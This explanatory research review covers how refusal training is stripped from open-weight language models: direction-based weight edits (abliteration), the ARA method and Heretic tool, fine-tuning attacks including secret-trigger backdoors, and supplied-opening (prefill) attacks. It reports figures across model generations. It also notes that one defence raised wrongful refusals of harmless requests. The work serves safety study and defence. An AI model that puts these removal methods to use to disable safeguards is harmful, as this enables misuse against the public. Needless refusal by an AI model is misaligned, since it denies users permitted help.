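Arditi and colleagues then changed the weights so that the models could no longer produce the pattern. The edit requires no examples of harmful answers because the prompts are used only to find the direction. The researchers estimated the computing cost at under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. The edit also did little damage. In the largest model of each series, MMLU scores changed by at most 1.4 percentage points, though scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

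How well the edit worked on Llama 2 depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. The edited 7-billion-parameter model complied with 22.6% of 159 harmful requests with Meta's default system prompt and 79.9% without it. An attacker can leave the system prompt out, so the higher figure is a better measure of the risk of misuse. The system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models.

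*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities. It finds a separate direction for each kind rather than a single shared one. Pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, but several components of refusal remained after directions were removed. An edit aimed at one direction may therefore leave some refusals in place. Arditi and colleagues called their single-direction result an existence proof and warned that it might not hold for future models.

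### A different test from fine-tuning

A model could resist a direction-based edit and still lose its refusals after fine-tuning on a few harmful examples. The edit works only if the estimated direction captures most of what produces refusal, so it can fail because refusals depend on many directions or because the estimate was poor. An attacker who fine-tunes the model doesn't need to know where in the network refusal comes from.

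Conversely, a model defended against fine-tuning can still be vulnerable to direct weight edits. Young cites tests on Llama-3.1-8B in which a simple weight edit succeeded 79% to 98% of the time despite such defences. Young did no fine-tuning, and none of TamperBench's nine attacks was an edit of this kind, so their results cover different ways of removing safety training.

### The claim that older edits fail on newer models

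Philipp Emanuel Weidmann develops Heretic, a free tool that automates weight editing. He says the standard edits usually work easily on older models but tend to be "woefully inadequate" on the latest generation. He made the claim when presenting Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), his own replacement for those edits.

ARA searches for changes to the chosen weight matrices that make their outputs on harmful prompts resemble their outputs on harmless ones, while leaving the harmless outputs nearly unchanged. It doesn't estimate a direction, so if the older edits work less well on newer models because those models spread refusal over more directions, ARA should lose less of its effect than they do.

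Weidmann offered little evidence. He published it with a proposed change to Heretic's code, and the comparison he reported between ARA and the older edits covers only one model, gpt-oss-20b. He also had an interest in the new method's success. But he has edited many models, so his impression was worth testing independently.

### Five pairs of releases

Young edited an older and a newer model from each of four series, plus a smaller Qwen pair. The series were Qwen, Gemma, Mistral Small and OLMo, which comes from the Allen Institute for AI and has openly released training data. The newer models came out 9 to 23 months after the older ones.

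Young applied three direction-based edits and ARA to every model, and a fourth direction-based edit to the small pair. Each edit had 100 search trials. Among the trials that stayed under the cap on KL divergence, Young chose the version that refused least on a development set, then tested it on a separate set of 972 harmful prompts, using the WildGuard judge to identify refusals.

The table gives the share of the 972 prompts that each model refused, with the older release first. The direction-based figures are averages over the three or four edits.

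| Older and newer model | Released | Unedited | After direction-based edits | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | September 2024, August 2026 | 76.8%, 89.9% | 31.3%, 42.1% | 6.1%, 40.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | June 2024, April 2026 | 88.3%, 89.3% | 61.4%, 66.1% | 26.6%, 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | March 2025, December 2025 | 83.2%, 84.1% | 21.5%, 58.3% | 13.3%, 10.8% |
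| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | September 2024, June 2025 | 55.7%, 73.6% | 14.5%, 13.2% | 4.9%, 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | September 2024, February 2026 | 72.1%, 88.5% | 24.8%, 42.1% | 4.7%, 18.9% |

After the direction-based edits, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower than the older one's (Mistral Small) to 37 points higher (OLMo). After ARA, it ranged from 26 points lower (Gemma) to 34 points higher (the larger Qwen pair).

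The OLMo pair fits Weidmann's claim best. The two unedited models refused almost equally often, the older edits worked much less well on the newer model, and ARA worked about equally well on both. The larger Qwen pair fits the claim worst, because ARA lost more of its effect on the newer model than the older edits did. An unlucky ARA run may partly explain this, since a publicly available ARA version of Qwen3.8-27B refused only 26.4% of the prompts.

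Young predicted that the newer model would keep more refusals under every method. The prediction held for none of the four main pairs. It did hold for the larger Qwen pair when Young used a different judge and counted harmful answers instead of refusals.

Some of the newer models also refused more before any edit, which can be accounted for by measuring the share of original refusals that survive. By this measure, only OLMo clearly improved. After direction-based edits, the share was 43 points higher in the newer OLMo model than in the older one (95% interval 26 to 61). It was about 14 points higher in the newer small Qwen model, but that interval included zero. In the other three pairs, the difference was between −7 and +6 points, too small to distinguish from no change.

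### How much could be chance

When Young repeated the ten edits on the small Qwen pair, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. With ARA, the newer model's refusal rate was 14 points higher than the older one's in the first run, but the difference disappeared in the second.

Young edited the larger models only once per method, so the estimate of chance variation for them comes from the small pair. The standard deviation of one run, σ, was about 9.2 points. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of

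σ√2 ≈ 13 points,

so a difference between two models under one method has to exceed about 26 points to lie more than two standard deviations from zero. Averaging over three methods lowers that threshold to about 15 points. The OLMo difference of 37 points passes easily, but the larger Qwen pair's 11 points does not.

This calculation assumes that chance matters equally at every refusal rate. Young also tried a model in which it matters less near 0% and 100%:

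σ(p) = 0.83 × p(1 − p),

where p is the refusal rate as a fraction. A model that refuses half the prompts then has a standard deviation of about 21 points, while one that refuses 5% has a standard deviation of about 4. Under this second assumption, ARA's large effects in Qwen and Gemma could be due to chance. Only the increase in OLMo under direction-based edits exceeded chance variation under both assumptions, and even that result fails if σ is at the top of its plausible range. Ten repeated runs were too few to show which assumption is better.

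The OLMo result has some other support. The newer model kept more refusals under all three direction-based edits, and the average difference was 32 points when a second judge model, Qwen3Guard, scored the responses. Using a second judge matters because the Allen Institute developed both OLMo and WildGuard, and used about 50,000 prompts from WildGuard's dataset to train both OLMo releases.

However, nobody has validated WildGuard on the answers of edited models, and Young did not have a person check a sample. Young also switched reasoning off, although the newer Qwen models are set up to reason before answering and refusals can arise in that reasoning. The paper is a single-author preprint, so the OLMo finding needs independent replication before anyone treats it as established.

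### Gemma's dependence on the test prompts

Young drew 772 of the 972 prompts from four public benchmarks. The other 200, all requests for malicious code, came from a collection Young had helped compile. The choice of prompts reversed the result for Gemma under direction-based edits.

| Gemma 4 compared with Gemma 2 | Public benchmarks | Malicious-code requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5.7 points lower | 27.0 points higher |
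| After direction-based edits | 6.8 points lower | 49.3 points higher |
| After ARA | 32.4 points lower | 1.5 points lower |

The overall increase of about 5 points is the weighted average of a small decrease and a large increase:

(772 × −6.8 + 200 × 49.3) / 972 ≈ 4.7.

If the test had included half as many code requests, the overall difference would have been close to zero. Before any edit, Gemma 4 refused many more of the code requests than Gemma 2 did, so Google may have strengthened its training on that topic in particular. But ARA removed the effect of any such strengthening, leaving few refusals of code requests in either model.

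One failed edit also affects the Gemma average. The simplest direction-based method left Gemma 4 refusing 90.1% of the prompts, slightly more than the unedited model. Excluding this edit changes the direction-based result for Gemma from 5 points more refusal in the newer model to 1 point less. ARA reduced Gemma 4's refusals to 0.6%, so an auditor who tried only the simplest direction-based method might wrongly conclude that the model's safety training was extremely durable.

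OLMo's increase was 45 points on the public benchmarks and 5 points on the code requests, and it did not depend on the prompts in this way. Many of the edited models refused no code requests, which left little room for a difference there.

### Explanations that do not involve deeper safety training

A newer model can resist an edit because of its architecture. The Gemma and OLMo models, for example, rescale each component's output by multiplying different numbers by different amounts, which can restore part of a direction that an edit removed. Suppose an edited component outputs (0.8, −0.6), which contains none of the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the model then doubles the first number, the output becomes (1.6, −0.6), and its dot product with the direction is 0.48 instead of zero.

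To measure the effect of the rescaling, Young corrected one of the three direction-based edits for it. Refusal fell by a further 4 points in Gemma 2 and 20 in Gemma 4, and by 3 points in OLMo 2 and 8 in Olmo 3.1. Some of the newer models' apparent resistance to that edit was therefore a side effect of their design. The correction only narrowed the gap between the two OLMo models under this edit from 61 to 57 points. In Gemma 4, it also did serious damage, lowering average capability by 21 points.

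A newer model's later layers might also compensate more strongly for an edit, even if its safety training was no better. Young did not measure this self-repair. The newer Qwen models also use a different kind of attention in most layers, which could change how well an edit works.

The wording of refusals in the training data might explain the OLMo result. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and traced its vulnerability partly to refusals that begin alike. The argument uses stable rank, which is close to 1 when a set of changes lies mostly along one direction and rises as the changes spread over more directions. For the first tokens that a model learns to produce in its refusals,

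stable rank = 1 / f,

where f is the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. If 90% begin with the same token, the stable rank is about 1.1. With four equally common openings it is 4. Labunets found that more varied openings could also spread the resulting changes inside the model over more directions, and that a single-direction edit then removed fewer refusals. The first token may matter so much because safety training acts mainly on the start of an answer.

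If the developers of Olmo 3.1 used more varied refusals, its safety training would involve more directions and be deeper in that sense. But Labunets tested only a small model from the older generation, and Young did not measure stable rank in the larger models. The OLMo training data are public, so someone could check how the refusals in the two releases begin. Even a clear difference would not show that the newer model's safety training is harder to remove by fine-tuning.

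Release date may be a poor predictor of how easily refusals can be removed. Young cites a study by Hadetskyi and colleagues that applied one direction-based procedure to 24 open models. The ease of removal varied between models and did not depend on size. The best predictors were the safety training method and the architecture.

### Edited models in circulation

Hobbyists have often removed refusals more thoroughly than Young's procedure did. Young tested eight publicly available edited models, made from five of the ten originals. On average they refused 6.4% of the harmful prompts, and four refused less than Young's best edit of the same original. One version of Olmo 3.1 32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8% for Young's best version, and one version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4%, compared with 14.0%. The four models that refused less differed more from their originals than Young's versions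 did, but their average capability was within a point of the originals'.

Young therefore measured Olmo 3.1's resistance only to particular edits, using a limited search. That resistance might slow down someone who relies on an older method, but it gives little protection once someone has published a successful edit for others to download.

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, had over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 NPR report on WXXI News. The head of Alice, an AI security company, said that abliterating a model once required a senior data scientist but now takes an internet connection and a cheap laptop.

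In May 2026, the Financial Times tried editing weights directly and reported removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The Irish Times carried a version of the article as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The edited model answered questions that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 also answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code to steal credit card details. Google replied that abliteration was a known technical challenge for all open models.

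These tests confirm that people with little expertise can remove safety training from fairly recent models. They don't show whether this is easier or harder than with older models, because the newspaper reported no refusal rates and no matching test of an earlier release.

Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads, and that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Those are his own figures. The Gemma claim is plausible because ARA left few refusals in that model when Young tried it, but the speed is also partly due to Weidmann having a finished tool and waiting for the release.

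The tenfold rise in edited models reflects demand and better tools as well as how resistant models are to editing. Developers have released more open-weight models, and each can have many edited versions. The count also includes any edit that its uploader labels as abliterated, whether or not it worked well. The count could rise even as models became more resistant, if better tools more than made up for the added difficulty or if people published several attempts at a model that was hard to edit.

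The OLMo pair shows that such counts can be misleading. The older edits removed most of OLMo 2 32B's refusals, yet it was the only one of the ten original models for which Young found no edited version by anyone else. Olmo 3.1 32B resisted those edits much better, but someone had already published a version that refused almost nothing.

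## How far into an answer safety training reaches

Fine-tuning may remove refusals so easily because safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, named this pattern shallow safety alignment and measured it in Llama 2 and Gemma. Three of them had also worked on the 2023 fine-tuning experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Depth here means position in the answer, not how many parts of the network produce refusal or how well refusal survives further training. If safety training reached further into the answers of later models, it might, but wouldn't necessarily, be harder to remove by fine-tuning.

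### Comparing a chat model with its base model

Qi and colleagues took the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments and used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each. They gave each request and the first part of its answer to a chat model and to the base model behind it, then compared the two predictions for the next token. The average difference at token position k can be written as

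D(k) = (1/n) Σ KL( P_chat(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ),

where x is the request, y is the harmful answer and the sum runs over all n pairs. A high D(k) means that training after the base model stage changed the prediction at that position a lot.

For the 7-billion-parameter versions of both Llama 2 and Gemma, D(k) was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on, when the chat models predicted the next words much as their base models did. D(k) reflects every difference between a chat model and its base model, including the effects of instruction training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

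The chat models' refusals also usually opened with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues put these openings at the start of the base models' answers and let the models, which had no safety training, continue from there. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

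| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

When its answer starts with a five-word apology, a base model appears almost as safe as a chat model. Its pretraining data included many refusals, so it has learned how to continue them. Safety training could therefore produce a model that behaves safely just by making such openings likely.

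Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57.0% of the time. Safety training may still have some effect at later positions, since the model avoided harm in 43% of cases even after 40 harmful tokens. But some of those cases may be poor answers rather than effects of safety training, because even the base model gave harmful answers to only 68.6% of the requests.

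### Where fine-tuning acts first

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 harmful examples from 2023 and tracked each token position separately. The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

At the start of fine-tuning, the first few tokens of the answer had by far the highest loss because a chat model gives a compliant opening a very low probability. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a token with a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a token with a probability of 50%. The gradients were also larger at the early positions, so the first updates mostly changed how the model began its answers. After a few steps, the fine-tuned model's predictions differed most from the original chat model's at the same early positions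 where the chat model had differed from its base model.

This alone is weak evidence that refusal depends on the first words of an answer. Those words are usually the hardest to predict, so many kinds of fine-tuning probably change them most. A better test is to hold the early tokens fixed and see whether the model still refuses, as one of the group's two remedies does.

### Training a model to recover

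The first remedy extends safety training to later positions. A model can make a harmful answer very unlikely by giving its first token a probability near zero, even if it would readily continue the answer once that token was in place. Qi and colleagues therefore trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. The refusal directly followed the request in half the cases and followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer in the rest, where the model had to break off mid-sentence and refuse. They also mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's own original answers to preserve its general behaviour.

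| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model kept most of its general ability after the remedy. Its MMLU score rose from 46.3 to 46.6, while its score on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, fell from 51.8 to 49.5. D(k) also rose at the later positions, but this shows only that the predictions changed, not that they became safer, so the attack results are better evidence that the remedy worked.

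The model whose safety training reached much further into the answer held up somewhat better than the original when the researchers fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful examples still removed its refusals. This is probably the paper's most important result about durability, because harmful fine-tuning is the attack that matters most for open-weight models.

### Protecting the first five tokens

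The second remedy changes the fine-tuning itself. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the training answer, however far the model has already moved. The modified version multiplies each token's gradient by

w = 2 / (1 + (P_new / P_old)^β),

where P_old is the probability that the original chat model gave the token and P_new is its current probability. At the start the two are equal and w is 1. As the model moves towards the training answer, w shrinks, and a larger β makes it shrink faster. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was, w is about 0.02 with a β of 2 and 0.89 with a β of 0.1. The third token has then almost stopped changing, while the thirtieth can keep going.

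The next table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered after ordinary fine-tuning and after protected fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, no model answered more than 1.8% of them.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9%, 4.6% | 81.6%, 1.9% |
| Unconditionally obedient identity | 79.5%, 8.1% | 83.6%, 9.1% |
| Harmful answers tied to a secret trigger, tested with it | 90.9%, 10.9% | 82.3%, 1.9% |
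| Summaries of conversations | 23.4%, 3.2% | 2.0%, 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4%, 3.2% | 2.8%, 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3%, 2.0% | 2.9%, 1.7% |

Performance on the customer's task was usually only slightly worse. Llama's accuracy in mathematics was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the other scores differed by two points at most.

These results support the shallow account much better than the D(k) curves do. Fine-tuning could change the later tokens with almost no constraint, and the models still refused, so for Llama 2 and Gemma the attack seems to work mainly by changing how the answer opens. However, the tests let each model begin its own answer. A model fine-tuned this way has still learned from the later parts of harmful answers, and it might readily continue one if someone else wrote the first few words.

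The method is useful for a provider that controls the fine-tuning, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss instead. Zhang and colleagues compared existing methods and found that treating the first tokens differently worked best, though far from perfectly.

### Why safety training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues gave a simple reason for the pattern. People who write example answers for a model don't normally begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on answers the model itself produces, so once the model always opens with a refusal, it has no chance to learn what to do after a harmful opening.

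That explains why models learn little about harmful continuations, but not why training changes them so little over the rest of the refusal, which is in the training data. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to autoregressive consistency, the base model's tendency to continue whatever it has started.

The argument starts from the probabilities the base model assigns to words. Before safety training, the model may have only a 2% chance of starting its answer to a harmful request with a refusal. But if the answer already reads "I cannot fulfill your", the model may assign a 99% probability to "request" as the next word.

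A token's gradient depends on how wrong the model was about it. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the loss pushes up that token's raw score with a strength of 1 − p. In this example, the strength is 0.98 at the opening and 0.01 at "request", so the opening gets nearly all of the training even though the developer supplied the whole refusal.

The later predictions have hardly changed, so at the next step the model is still confident about them and their gradients stay small. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for training on written refusals and for preference training. If the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the raw scores. For ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.14C.

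Lyu and colleagues accept that their measurements support only a weaker form of the proof's assumption. They measured next-token probabilities on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, then levelled off at around 0.5 rather than close to 1. With ε at 0.5, the limit is C, which is no real restriction. By the simpler calculation, a token with a probability of 0.5 still gets about half the push of one with a probability near 0, so safety training would be weaker at later positions but would still have an effect. The proof for many training steps also requires the total change in the weights to be small, which partly guarantees the conclusion.

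The mechanism is still plausible. It comes from the base model's skill at continuing text, which pretraining is meant to improve, and the measurements looked similar for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. A developer that trains a new model on ordinary refusals can therefore expect its safety training to be shallow too. Avoiding this would take different training data or a different objective.

### Harmful text after a refusal has begun

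If models tend to continue whatever they have started, they are also vulnerable after the opening of an answer. Lyu and colleagues let a refusal run for a random number of tokens, inserted a short piece of a harmful answer and had the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 2 9B each produced harmful content more than 75% of the time.

The group then gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of extra safety training. The table shows how often each version produced harmful content after 25 and after 100 tokens of harmful text.

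| Extra training | Harmful text at the opening | Harmful text inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3%, 84.3% | 76.6%, 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful opening | 3.8%, 20.9% | 18.4%, 34.3% |
| Recovery from harmful text inside a refusal | 6.5%, 21.2% | 2.7%, 5.9% |

The method in the second row is a version of Qi and colleagues' first remedy. It also helped a lot with inserted text, but much less than with openings. The third method trained the model to return to the refusal from the position where it was most likely to continue the harmful answer. Tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B gave broadly similar results, although on Gemma the third method did worse than the second against harmful openings.

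A token count alone therefore doesn't fully describe how far safety training reaches into an answer, because a model might refuse for 200 tokens and still switch to complying when the text changes direction. These experiments tested supplied text and jailbreak prompts, so they don't show whether the third method makes refusals harder to remove by fine-tuning.

### Elasticity

A different theory attributes the fragility to the amount of data used in each stage of training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a fine-tuned model tends to spring back towards what it learned in pretraining, a tendency the paper calls elasticity.

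In this theory, a language model is a tool for compressing text. A good predictor can store text in few bits, because a token with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with 1/8 takes three. Training a model to predict its data is therefore equivalent to training it to compress that data.

A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. If it has to handle a huge pretraining collection and a small safety dataset together, it saves the most bits overall by fitting the large collection well. When a third, still smaller dataset arrives and disturbs the balance, the theory says that the fit to each of the older datasets worsens roughly in inverse proportion to its size:

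change in fit to dataset i ∝ 1 / (size of dataset i).

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the same disturbance damages the model's fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

The derivation makes strong simplifications. It reduces the vocabulary to two tokens, assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, and treats the model as if it were compressing all three datasets at once. In an actual fine-tuning attack, the model sees the harmful examples last and without any pretraining data, so the order of the datasets should matter, which the theory leaves out.

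Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first was that moving a model back towards its earlier state is easier than moving it forward. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets, saving each model at three stages. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones (backwards), and the reverse (forwards). Training backwards had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were very small, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for Llama 2 13B on safety data. But an earlier version's answers may be easier to predict, which would also lower the loss.

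The second prediction was that more thorough safety training is lost faster under unsafe fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline levelled off after the initial drop. If this holds for full-scale safety training, a developer can't make refusals durable just by adding more of the same data.

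### Whether newer models should spring back faster

Elasticity predicts a difference between generations, because newer models tend to be larger and pretrained on more tokens. Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens of pretraining. In both series, the larger or longer-trained models lost their safety faster at first and more slowly afterwards.

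The evidence on size agrees with Bowen and colleagues' results, and here too larger models may just learn everything faster. The evidence on pretraining is more limited, because it comes from one small model and covers only a 50% increase in the amount of pretraining. Ji and colleagues say that cost kept them from testing elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and safety training. They also leave open how much data it takes for the effect to appear and whether, in quantitative terms, it grows with model size.

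Comparisons between released models don't support the prediction. Russinovich and colleagues found that models from 2024 and later ones differed little after fine-tuning. Newer pretraining might have made safety training more fragile while better safety training made up for it, but this explanation isn't very satisfying because it relies on two unmeasured effects happening to cancel out.

In TamperBench, the attacked Llama 3 chat models lost their refusals but stayed better than their base models at answering questions, so they did not simply return to their base models. Like safety training, instruction training uses far less data than pretraining, so elasticity should have removed that skill too. The attackers' examples were questions with helpful answers, which probably preserved the skill. The content of the new data seems to matter at least as much as the relative sizes of the old datasets.

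### Supplied openings in later models

The D(k) curve requires both the chat model and its base model, and developers don't always release the base model. Supplying the opening of a response is a more practical test. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 32 open-weight models from 13 families, most of them from 2024 and 2025, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. The opening imitated the start of a model's reasoning about how to carry out the harmful request. As a control, the researchers also put the same text at the end of the user's prompt. A judge model voted nine times on each response, and a response counted as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was unsafe.

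The strongest version of the text raised the average share of unsafe responses by only 3 to 5 percentage points when it was placed at the end of the prompt. The same text at the start of the response raised the share by 35 points in models that reasoned first and 41 points in models that answered directly. Recent models had evidently learned to resist such text when it came from users, but much less so when it appeared to be their own. The most extreme case was Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, released in August 2025, whose share of unsafe responses rose from 0.6% to 96.5% on one set of requests.

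So the problem did not disappear after Llama 2. Some later models did much better than others, though, and there are signs of progress within the Qwen series. The table shows unsafe responses to the Sorry-Bench requests from three models, all of which reasoned before answering.

| Model | Released | Text at end of prompt | Text at start of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | April 2025 | 16.8% | 35.0% |
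| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | July 2025 | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | September 2025 | 5.8% | 10.5% |

The first two models have the same size and architecture, so later training is the likely cause of the difference. Much of the improvement was in the reasoning. In the final answers alone, the supplied opening led to unsafe content 14% of the time for the April model, 8% for the July model and 7% for the September model.

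OpenAI's gpt-oss models were among the three safest of the 32, and their resistance depended partly on reasoning. On AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, gpt-oss-120b produced no unsafe responses after a harmful opening if it reasoned first. When the researchers made it answer directly, 35.2% of its responses were unsafe. Reasoning gives a model more chances to recover from a harmful opening, but anyone with the weights can skip that step.

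### Commercial models

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on seven commercial models, using two interfaces for DeepSeek V3.2. These are the shares of unsafe responses on AdvBench.

| Model | No attack | Opening supplied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, fill-in-the-middle interface | 40.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prefix interface | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | 83.9% |
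| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.7% | 1.2% |

The interfaces differ too much for the table to be used to rank how deep each company's safety training goes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's interface let users begin the answer, so its 3.5% rate is fairly good evidence that the model or its surrounding safeguards can recover. Li and colleagues sent OpenAI's models the same kind of message, but a service may treat such text as an earlier turn instead of continuing from it. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, did about as well as GPT-5.2, which suggests that the low rates are due more to the interface than to progress between generations. Grok's low rate was partly due to a separate safety mechanism that returned errors.

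### Resisting prompts and resisting fine-tuning

Several developers have made their models better at withstanding jailbreaks and attacks that supply the opening of the answer. Li and colleagues gave each model a worst-case score across their attacks, averaged over five sets of requests. Ministral 3 14B Instruct, from December 2025, scored 40 points better than the older Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. But Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, GLM-4.5-Air and openPangu-Embedded-7B, all from the second half of 2025, scored worse than Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024.

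The gains did not carry over to fine-tuning. The same Ministral model answered most harmful requests after Russinovich and colleagues fine-tuned it. An even clearer example is gpt-oss-20b, which was the safest of the 32 models Li and colleagues tested, including when they supplied the opening of the answer. Training it on a single harmful request removed most of its refusals. Supplied openings also barely affected GPT-4o mini, but it became harmful when Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned it.

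A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the model can resist a jailbreak by detecting it, but fine-tuning changes the weights that detection depends on. A developer could therefore report large, real improvements in jailbreak resistance from one release to the next without making safety training any harder to remove.

### Research prototypes from 2026

Some recent work on depth studies modified models that no developer has released. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that the opening of an answer controls the rest and try to use this. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to begin every reply by assessing the user's intent and writing down whether to comply or refuse. With the simpler of their two rewards, the average share of safe replies on five tests of harmful conversations rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen. Both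 models also refused harmless requests more often, and on one test Qwen's rate of wrong refusals rose from 7.2% to 26.4%.

In a token-by-token KL analysis, the training had most of its effect on the short deliberation at the start. When the researchers forced the decision to be a refusal, the reply was always safe, even before the training. Similarly, base models behaved well when their replies began with an apology. The forced-refusal result suggests that the opening still steers the rest of the answer in a 2025 model, but the KL result applies to the added training, not to the safety training that Meta or Alibaba had given the original models.

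Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, instead trained reasoning models to keep their reasoning safe as well as their answers. They also tested several released models on a benchmark that scores the safety of both out of 100. Claude 4 Sonnet got 99.0 for its final answers and 48.9 for its reasoning, and Qwen3-32B got 96.5 and 34.0. The training method raised the reasoning score of DeepSeek's R1 from 38.0 to 73.0 and its answer score from 94.6 to 98.8. A safe final answer can therefore follow unsafe reasoning. This is the opposite of the pattern in Llama 2, which began its answers safely but would still continue harmful text.

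These scores give some indication of which parts of a response are safe, but they aren't D(k) curves and don't measure resistance to fine-tuning. The released Qwen and gpt-oss models are better evidence of what developers have done than the prototypes, which show what developers could do.

### From easily removed to shallow

The fact that a few fine-tuning examples can remove safety training is weak evidence that the training is shallow, though people often treat it as proof. Fine-tuning can overwrite almost any behaviour, deep or shallow, because the attacker chooses the training answers and can repeat them until the model complies.

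In terms of probabilities, the evidence changes the odds by a factor of

P(removed | shallow) / P(removed | deep).

If an attack would succeed 99% of the time against shallow safety training and 95% of the time against deep safety training, a success is only 1.04 times as likely when the training is shallow. It is therefore very weak evidence that the training is shallow.

Two of the experiments suggest that the second probability is high. Qi and colleagues' recovery training made safety reach much further into the answer, and harmful fine-tuning still removed it. Ji and colleagues also trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, then fine-tuned them on negative ones. The positive tone faded as the safety training did, quickly at first and then more slowly. A review's tone runs through the whole text and doesn't depend on a stock opening phrase, so a behaviour can be easy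 to reverse even if it isn't shallow.

How quickly fine-tuning removes safety training is more informative than whether it can. Six training steps were enough for Llama 2, and the uniform openings of its refusals help to explain why. If nearly every refusal begins with one of two phrases, a few examples can teach the model to avoid both, whatever the request is about. Safety training that worked in many different ways at many positions in the answer might take more examples to remove. However, larger models lose their refusals faster, and models with more pretraining may too, and neither difference has to involve how far into an answer safety training reaches.

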